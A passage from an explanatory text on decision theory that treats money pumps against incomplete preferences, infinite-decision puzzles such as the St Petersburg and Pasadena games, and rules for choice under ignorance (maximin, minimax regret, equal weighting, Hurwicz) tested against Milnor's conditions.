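Someone with incomplete preferences is harder to exploit than someone with cyclic preferences, whose choices the dean can predict. Suppose she owns the painting and can't rank the bicycle against either the painting or the painting minus a dollar. A trader offers her the bicycle for the painting, then offers to trade back if she pays a dollar. The rule of taking any maximal option permits both trades, which would leave her with the painting and a dollar less. But it also permits her to keep the bicycle, so the trader may end up with the painting and no dollar.

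Gustafsson argues that the mere possibility of paying shows that something is wrong, because paying for what one could have kept is irrational. If a sequence of choices is irrational, then so is at least one of the choices or the agent's beliefs or preferences. Neither exchange looks irrational on its own, and the agent's beliefs are in order, so her preferences must be at fault. Hedden would again deny that a sequence can be irrational. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that the money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

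She could also adopt a policy of never completing a series of trades if another available series would have brought her something she prefers. A contributor to the discussion of the LessWrong post *Why Not Subagents* defends such a policy, called the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, after trading away the painting, she keeps the bicycle instead of paying a dollar to get the painting back. She also has to look ahead, because if the trader is going to offer the painting and a dollar in exchange for the bicycle, she must accept the first trade to get that dollar.

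The Caprice Rule also conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, because what she may do with the bicycle depends on what she gave up for it. But it requires much less of her than resolute choice requires of the academic. She never has to turn down something she prefers to what she keeps, whereas the academic has to turn down C. Incomplete preferences therefore seem easier to defend than cyclic ones.

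### Wine that improves forever

An agent can have complete and transitive preferences and still have no best option. In Pollock's 1983 example, an immortal owns a bottle of wine that gets better every day. Suppose that drinking it on day *n* is worth *n*/(*n* + 1), and never drinking it is worth 0. Day 1 is worth 1/2, day 2 is worth 2/3, and every day is worse than the next. If the owner compares drinking today with drinking tomorrow each day, she will always wait and never drink the wine.

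The same difficulty arises if someone may choose any number *x* from 0 up to but not including 1, and receives utility *x*. Whichever number she chooses, (*x* + 1)/2 is also available and is larger. So no option is best, even though no utility exceeds 1.

By a mathematical theorem, a best option always exists if the options form a non-empty, closed and bounded set of numbers and the utility function is continuous. A set is closed if it contains every number that its members get arbitrarily close to, and bounded if it doesn't extend to infinity. A utility function is continuous if it has no sudden jumps. The numbers from 0 up to but not including 1 form a bounded set that isn't closed. Adding 1 makes the set closed, and 1 is then the best choice if larger numbers have higher utility.

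Adding the missing option doesn't help the wine's owner. If we represent drinking on day *n* by the number *n*/(*n* + 1), these numbers approach 1, and never drinking the wine is the option that belongs at 1. That option is already on her list, and its utility is 0. The set is closed and bounded, but the theorem doesn't apply because the utility climbs towards 1 and then drops to 0.

A finite list always has a best option if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. An infinite list can also have one if the agent might die before acting. Suppose the wine is worth *n* on day *n*, and its owner has a 0.99 chance of surviving each day. Planning to drink it on day *n* then has an expected value of *n* × 0.99ⁿ, which is highest on days 99 and 100, at about 36.6. Real agents may therefore never face Pollock's problem, but it still shows that "choose the best" can fail as a criterion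 of right choice as well as a procedure.

### Satan's Apple

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described a related case in 2004. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. Nothing bad happens if she takes finitely many, but God expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She wants as much apple as possible, but cares far more about staying.

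Let piece *n* be worth 1/2ⁿ, so that the whole apple is worth 1, and let expulsion be worth −100. Whatever Eve does with the other pieces, taking piece *n* gives her a little more apple and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so taking it is better than leaving it. But if she takes every piece, she gets 1 − 100 = −99.

If Eve could settle everything with one decision, she could take the first twenty pieces and stop, missing less than a millionth of the apple's value. Taking twenty-one would be slightly better, so no finite plan is best, but any of them is far better than taking everything. If she has to choose piece by piece and can't bind herself to a plan, she may be unable to follow even a good one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that she may then lose the Garden without being irrational, because she can't bind herself.

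Gustafsson warns that if choosing any sequence with a worse result than some alternative were a sign of irrationality, clearly rational preferences would be irrational in some infinite cases. The money-pump argument against cyclic preferences therefore relies on the narrower claim that the agent pays an exploiter for something she could have kept. Hedden, who discusses infinite decisions alongside money pumps, doesn't need this distinction, because Hedden treats only Eve's individual decisions as open to criticism.

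### The St Petersburg game

Sometimes the list is short and the trouble is in the scores. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. In the usual modern version, the player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the expected utility is:

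(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, so the player should pay any finite price for one game. Few people would pay $100, since they would have only a 1 in 64 chance of winning more than that.

The infinite score also stops the formula from distinguishing between options. A version of the game that pays an extra dollar whatever happens is better, but it scores the same. A one-in-a-billion chance of playing the game also scores the same. If the walker with the umbrella thinks each of her options gives her some chance of playing the game, however small, both score infinity and the rain no longer affects the comparison.

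Each prize is finite, so the game is also worth more than any prize it can pay. Suppose someone has a ticket for one game and, after seeing the result, can trade her winnings plus $1 for a ticket to a second game. She will always make the trade, although she valued the two tickets equally before the first toss. Gustafsson's defence of expected utility avoids this difficulty because it covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes.

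In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling of someone's money adds the same amount of utility. For a player with no other money, the game is then worth the same as a certain $4. But if the prizes are $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, their logarithms double each time and the expected utility is infinite again. As long as utility has no upper limit, some series of prizes will have this effect.

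An upper limit on utility makes the value of the St Petersburg game finite. If the player's utility stops rising at 2²⁰, or about a million dollars, the first twenty terms contribute 1 each and all the rest together contribute 1, so the game is worth 21. The continuity condition also supports a limit. It requires some chance of the game, with nothing otherwise, to be exactly as good as $1. If the game has infinite value, no chance meets this requirement, because every positive chance is better than $1 and a zero chance is worse.

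### The Pasadena game

In 2004 Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published a game whose score is not even infinite. Someone again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes an odd number of tosses *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* dollars, and if it takes an even number, she loses that amount. She wins $2 if heads comes on the first toss, loses $2 if it comes on the second, wins about $2.67 on the third and loses $4 on the fourth. Multiplying each result by its probability gives:

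1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum approaches about 0.69. If we instead repeatedly add one winning term and then two losing terms, we use the same terms but the sum approaches about 0.35. With two winning terms for each losing term, it approaches about 1.04. We can get any total we like by choosing the right order, because the winning terms alone add up to infinity and the losing terms alone add up to minus infinity.

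The formula for expected utility sums over all outcomes but doesn't specify an order. Using the order of the tosses would be arbitrary, however natural it may seem, because a different device could offer the same prizes with the same probabilities without producing them in any order. The game's expected utility is therefore undefined, and so is that of any option with even a tiny chance of leading to the game.

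A version of the game that pays a dollar more in every case is still obviously better, by a dollar. The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed a rule that captures this. It takes the difference in utility between two options in each state, multiplies it by the probability of that state, and adds up the results. Here every difference is 1, so the better game comes out ahead by 1. The rule also ranks the better version of the St Petersburg game above the original. If the walker has the same small chance of playing the Pasadena game in the same states whichever option she takes, that chance cancels out and she can again decide based on the weather.

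Colyvan's rule doesn't determine whether to play the Pasadena game, because the differences between playing and not playing are the original terms, and their sum still depends on the order in which they are added. Kenny Easwaran instead considers many repetitions of the game. As the number of plays grows, the average result becomes more likely to be close to 0.69, which suggests a fair price of about 69 cents. That price is more helpful to someone who will play thousands of times than to someone who will play once.

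### Four responses

Each response works for some of these cases and not others:

| | Incomparable careers | Cyclic contracts | Ever-improving wine | Infinite or undefined scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take any maximal option | permits either | none exists | none exists | may permit a plainly worse game |
| Take a good enough option | permits either, if both are good enough | permits any that is good enough | permits any day that is late enough | needs another way to value the game |
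| Limit utility both above and below | no help | no help | no help | makes every score finite |
| Extend the rules of comparison | ranks some gambles between them | can exclude paying to keep A | no help, since the days already have a ranking | ranks some games but not all |

Taking something good enough is the only response that lets the wine's owner choose a day. A critic can object that whichever day she chooses, waiting one more would have been better. She can reply that this is true of every day, so it is no reason to pick a different one, and that drinking on any day is better than never drinking. Her reply is strongest when the possible gains from waiting shrink over time. If drinking on day *n* is worth *n*/(*n* + 1), then after day 999 she can gain at most 0.001 by waiting. If it is worth *n*, the possible gains never shrink, and any standard for "good enough" looks arbitrary.

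An upper limit on utility gives the St Petersburg game a finite score. The Pasadena game also needs a lower limit, because capping only the winnings would give it a score of minus infinity. But limits affect ordinary gambles too. Suppose the upper limit is 100 and an agent is sure of 99. She should refuse any gamble with more than a 1% chance of leaving her with 0, however large the prize. Without an upper limit, she should give up almost anything for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Both results are hard to accept, but an upper and a lower limit together give every gamble a finite score.

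Extended rules of comparison don't change her utilities, but they leave some pairs of options unranked. If she accepts only Colyvan's rule, she has no ranking between paying a dollar to play the Pasadena game and keeping the dollar. Both options are then maximal and neither is optimal, so she may choose either.

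## How each decision rule responds to a changed list or ranking

An agent who can't assign probabilities to the states has no expected utilities to compare, even if every prize is finite. Statisticians and economists have proposed other rules for this case. The rules differ in how their recommendations change when someone adds an option, divides the states differently or changes the utilities.

### Five rules and one table

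Suppose an agent has two options and there are two states. For rules that need her own probabilities, she assigns each state a probability of one half.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus that decisions should respect dominance, and says the hard part is choosing among the options that remain. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so dominance permits both.

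Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option. A's worst outcome is 0 and B's is 2, so maximin selects B. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in 1950 because he was concerned about how to specify prior probabilities.

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares how much each option could miss. With *u*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of option *a* in state *s*:

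*regret*(*a*, *s*) = (highest utility that any listed option has in *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)

The rule selects the option whose greatest regret is smallest. B falls 6 short of A in state 1, and A falls 4 short of B in state 2. The greatest regrets are 4 for A and 6 for B, so the rule selects A.

Maximin and minimax regret agree only in special cases, such as when the best available outcome is equally good in every state, because regret is then a fixed number minus utility. If B's utility in state 2 were 8, for example, the greatest regrets would be 8 for A and 6 for B, and both rules would select B.

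Equal weighting, or the Laplace rule, gives the same probability to every state for which the agent has no probability of her own, and then maximises expected utility. Under this rule, A scores 4 and B scores 3. Expected utility with her own credences of one half gives the same scores, so both rules select A.

### Adding a third option

Now add C, which pays 1 in state 1 and 9 in state 2.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst outcome | Greatest regret without C | Greatest regret with C | Expected utility |
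|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 1 | – | 7 | 5 |

Adding C raises the best outcome in state 2 from 4 to 9, so A's regret there rises to 9. B's regret in state 2 rises only to 5, so its maximum regret is still 6, in state 1. Minimax regret therefore switches from A to B, although it doesn't select C. This violates contraction consistency, because the rule selects B from the longer list but not after C is removed.

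Maximin still selects B. Expected utility and equal weighting now select C but still rank A above B. None of the three options dominates another, so dominance permits them all. A new option with values of 9 and 1 would dominate A and exclude it, but adding an option can never restore one that dominance has already excluded.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that minimax regret can be made to select any option that is best in some state if someone adds a suitable extra option. For instance, adding (20, −30) to A, B and C makes state 1 so important that the rule selects A, whose greatest regret is then 12. Adding (−30, 20) instead makes it select C, whose greatest regret is 11. The rule selects neither of the added options, so whoever draws up the list can influence the decision by adding options that won't be chosen.

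Only some additions can change which of the old options the rule favours. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a condition, weaker than contraction consistency, that rules out such a change when, in every state, some old option is at least as good as all the new ones. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret therefore can't produce the decoy effect, in which shoppers turn to a product because a plainly worse version of it has appeared beside it.

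Maximin safety, the rule in that paper's title, can produce the effect. In each state, it measures each option's margin over the worst option, and it selects the option whose smallest margin is largest. A and B tie at 0 because each is the worst option in one state. Adding the option (1, 3), which B dominates, gives B margins of 1 and 4 and A margins of 7 and 0, so the rule selects B. The paper presents maximin safety as about as reasonable as minimax regret, but a critic of minimax regret could accept that comparison and reject both rules.

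A list may also leave out a random choice between options, such as tossing a fair coin and taking A on heads and C on tails. Before the coin lands, the toss is worth 4.5 in every state, so it dominates B, which maximin and minimax regret both selected from A, B and C. Once the toss is added, both rules select it. Expected utility still selects C, because the toss scores between A and C. A critic can object that the toss leaves the agent with either A or C, each of which can turn out worse than B's worst outcome. Maximin favours the toss only if the agent evaluates it before the coin lands.

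### Splitting a state

Suppose the agent choosing between A and B splits state 2 into two states, each with the same payoffs as the original. A becomes (8, 0, 0) and B becomes (2, 4, 4). Equal weighting now gives each state a probability of one third, so A scores 8/3 and B scores 10/3. The rule selects B instead of A, although only the number of columns has changed.

Expected utility still favors A if the agent also divides the probability of state 2, for example into two probabilities of one quarter, because A still scores 4 and B scores 3. Repeating a column also doesn't change each option's worst outcome or greatest regret, or which options dominate others.

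*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) illustrates the problem with an investor who splits one state in two according to whether there is life on Mars. Equal weighting gives that state two shares of the probability instead of one. If the investor learns that there is no life on Mars, one share disappears and the best investment changes.

Splitting every state by the same question would have left the averages unchanged, so a defender could reply that the investor should have done that. This works in the Mars example, but not every distinction applies to every state. To say which list divides the states evenly, the agent would have to judge that no state on it is more probable than another, and she was using the rule because she had no such judgements.

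In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) considers treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. If only available options counted, A and B would leave state 2 undivided, but adding an option with outcomes (1, 9, 8) would split it. Equal weighting would then rank B above A, so adding an option could reorder the old ones. Counting every possible option avoids this, but it would probably create a huge number of states, because almost any difference between states would affect the outcome of some possible option.

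### Keeping the order and changing the distances

Replacing each utility in the original table with its square root keeps the outcomes in the same order. A is now worth about 2.83 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while B is worth about 1.41 and 2. The expected utility is about 1.41 for A and 1.71 for B, so the expected utility rule switches to B, as does equal weighting. The greatest regret is now 2 for A and about 1.41 for B, so minimax regret also switches to B. Maximin still selects B, and dominance still permits both.

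This is appropriate for expected utility, because utilities represent more than the order of outcomes. An agent who knows only that order can still apply maximin or dominance.

Maximin is sensitive to a different change, in which every option gains the same amount in one state. Suppose a tax refund worth 10 will arrive in state 2, whichever option the agent takes. A now pays 8 and 10, and B pays 2 and 14. Maximin switches from B to A, because the worst outcome is now 8 for A and 2 for B. The regrets and the difference in expected utility don't change, because both options gain 10. It may seem strange that money the agent will get anyway reverses her choice. A defender of maximin can answer that state 1 is now the one to guard against, and A is better in state 1.

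The table shows what each change does to the original verdict on A and B when it is made on its own.

| Rule | Original verdict | Add C | Split state 2 | Take square roots | Add 10 to both in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | permits both | same | same | same | same |
| Maximin | B | same | same | same | A above B |
| Minimax regret | A | B above A | same | B above A | same |
| Equal weighting | A | same | B above A | B above A | same |
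| Expected utility | A | same | same, if she divides the probability | B above A | same |

Dominance is the most stable rule in the table, but it never says which of the two options to take.

### Milnor's conditions

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules of this kind through the axioms they satisfy. Milnor's 1954 chapter of the same title sets out ten conditions for choice under ignorance, where the agent has no probabilities for the states, and tests four rules against them. The rules are equal weighting, maximin, minimax regret, and a rule Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes.

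All four rules satisfy six of the conditions. They rank every option, ignore how anyone labels the options and states, and prefer an option that is better in every state. Their rankings don't jump when utilities change gradually, don't depend on the scale of the utilities, and don't reorder the old options when someone adds one that an old option dominates. The rules differ on the other four conditions:

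| Condition | Equal weighting | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option never reorders the old ones | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Adding a constant to every option in one state changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes |
| Duplicating a state changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A fair toss between two equally good options is no worse than either | yes | yes | no | yes |

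Hurwicz's rule fails the last condition because tossing a coin between two options can lower the best payoff. If the rule gives equal weight to the best and worst outcomes, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both score 0.5. A coin toss between them has expected payoffs of (0.5, 0.5, 0), which score 0.25.

No rule satisfies all ten conditions. Milnor showed that equal weighting is the only rule that ranks every option, ignores labels, ranks one option above another when it is better in every state, and satisfies the conditions on adding an option and adding a constant. But equal weighting violates the condition on duplicating a state. This comparison does not apply to expected utility with the agent's own credences, because an agent who thinks one state more probable than another has a reason not to treat their labels as interchangeable.

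The game theorist Ken Binmore considers the condition on duplicating a state indispensable and rejects equal weighting for violating it. Gustafsson replies that this objection would rule out every plausible rival too. The proof uses dominance in the sense defined at the start of this section, which is more demanding than Milnor's condition:

1. (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good, because they differ only in which state gets which outcome.
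2. If duplicating the second state changes nothing, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) are equally good.
3. (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1) are equally good, for the same reason as in step 1.
4. If adding an option never reorders the others, an agent can compare all three options at once. By transitivity, (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) are then equally good.
5. But (2, 2, 1) dominates (2, 1, 1), so it must be better.

Step 4 holds under maximin and Hurwicz's rule, but step 5 fails because both options have a best outcome of 2 and a worst outcome of 1. These rules satisfy Milnor's dominance condition only because it is limited to cases where one option is better in every state. Leximin breaks ties between worst outcomes by comparing the second-worst outcomes, and so on. It respects dominance, but it violates step 2. It ranks (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally but ranks (1, 2, 2) above (2, 1, 1), because the second-worst outcome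 is 2 in the first and 1 in the second.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that Hurwicz had used similar reasoning to show, more generally, that only the best and worst outcomes can affect the ranking if a rule is transitive, ignores labels, is unaffected by duplicated states and meets a weak dominance condition. Under such a rule, Steps 1 to 3 make (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) equally good, and any option with the same best and worst outcomes but a middle outcome between 1 and 2 must be equally good too.

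With 100 states, an option that pays 1 in 99 of them and 0 in the other is then no better than one that pays 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. Most people would prefer the first option, but that may be because they assume 99 states are together more probable than one. Someone completely ignorant can't assume this, since she might have divided the possibilities differently. The post's author likes Hurwicz's approach but thinks focusing on the extremes is too restrictive. A commenter on the post concludes that someone who won't assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the cases in between.

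Maximin also compares options only by their worst payoffs, however bad the state in which those occur. If every option is worth between −1,000 and −999 in a meteor strike, and far more otherwise, maximin picks the option that does best in the strike, even though the options differ there by at most one unit of utility. Puppe and Schlag (2006) examine this objection by allowing different states to have different ranges of possible payoffs. If the ranges overlap, maximin is still the only rule that satisfies Milnor's conditions for it. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a rule can ignore those bad states and still satisfy the conditions. The conditions therefore don't require choosing by the payoffs in the meteor strike.

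### Whether regret may depend on what was available

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because removing an option the rule doesn't select can change which of the others it selects. He thought an undesirable option should have no such influence, and Binmore agrees. Sen, whose dinner guest had a good reason to violate contraction consistency, replies that we can't soundly judge a rule by such a condition without considering the context of the decision.

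*Econometrics For Decision Making* adds that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option dominates it. It concludes that violating the condition is not a good enough reason to dismiss the rule. The protection against dominated choices is real, but it covers only the options on the list. The rule selected only B from A, B and C, even though the coin toss, which was not on that list, dominated B.

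The comparison with the dinner guest is also imperfect. A second apple changes what it means to take the first, whereas C doesn't change the payoffs of A and B or the probabilities of the states. If the agent would feel bad about passing up C, expected utility can include that feeling in the outcome, as in the Allais choices. If regret is only the difference between two utilities, a defender still has to explain why a missed 9 should affect the choice between A and B.

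One explanation is that regret measures how large a mistake could turn out to be. If critics will compare a public planner's result with the best feasible one, the planner has a reason to keep the difference small, and the best feasible result does depend on the list of options. But such a planner is also the most vulnerable to anyone who can add options to the list.

Chernoff also objected that nobody had shown that equal differences in utility are equally regrettable, for example that falling from 11 to 9 is as regrettable as falling from 5 to 3. His other objection was that a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a large one in another. With the options (1, 0), (0, 50) and (100, −100), the greatest regrets are 99, 100 and 150, so the rule selects (1, 0) over (0, 50), giving up 50 in state 2 to gain 1 in state 1.

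Comparing options two at a time would stop a third option from affecting the comparison, but it can produce a cycle. With options A = (6, 3, 0), B = (0, 6, 3) and C = (3, 0, 6), the greatest regret is 3 for choosing A over B and 6 for choosing B over A. The same regrets arise for B against C and for C against A. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has no best option, like the academic with her three contracts.

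Averaging regrets instead keeps A ahead of B when C is added. Their average regrets are 2 and 3 without C, and 4.5 and 5.5 with it. But an option's average regret is the average of the best outcomes minus its expected utility, so this rule always makes the same choice as expected utility. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* proves that any rule based on regrets lets a third option reorder the others unless it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

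### What has to stay fixed for expected utility

If expected utility ranks A above B, it still does when C is added, because it scores each option separately. This holds only if the utilities, probabilities and descriptions of A and B stay the same, and adding C can change any of them.

C's presence on the list may be evidence about the states, as the offer of cocaine was evidence about the house. A scores higher than B only if the probability of state 2 is below 0.6, so if seeing C on the list raises that probability to 0.7, B scores higher, with 3.4 to A's 2.4. In cases like Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice, a new option can also change what she expects herself to do, and therefore how likely she thinks each prediction is.

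Utilities can change as well. Suppose getting nothing is worth −3 to the agent when she could have had 9, and her other utilities stay the same. A then scores 2.5 and falls below B.

Splitting a state is harmless only if the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the original state. An agent who notices two ways state 2 could happen may decide that it is more likely than she thought. If she raises its probability to two thirds, she gets the same scores as equal weighting gives, 8/3 for A and 10/3 for B.

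Describing an option in more detail can also matter, as it did with the button. If A's 0 in state 2 is the average of 4 when the agent is careful and −4 when she is careless, then doing A carefully scores 6, which is above B, and doing A carelessly scores 2, which is below B.

These possibilities make it harder to tell from someone's choices which rule she follows. Suppose she chooses A from the short list and B after C appears, as minimax regret recommends. A change in her credences alone can't make both choices maximise expected utility, because B has higher expected utility than A only if the probability of state 2 is above 0.6, and higher than C only if it is below 1/6. But she may still be maximising expected utility if C's arrival has changed the utilities she assigns to the outcomes.
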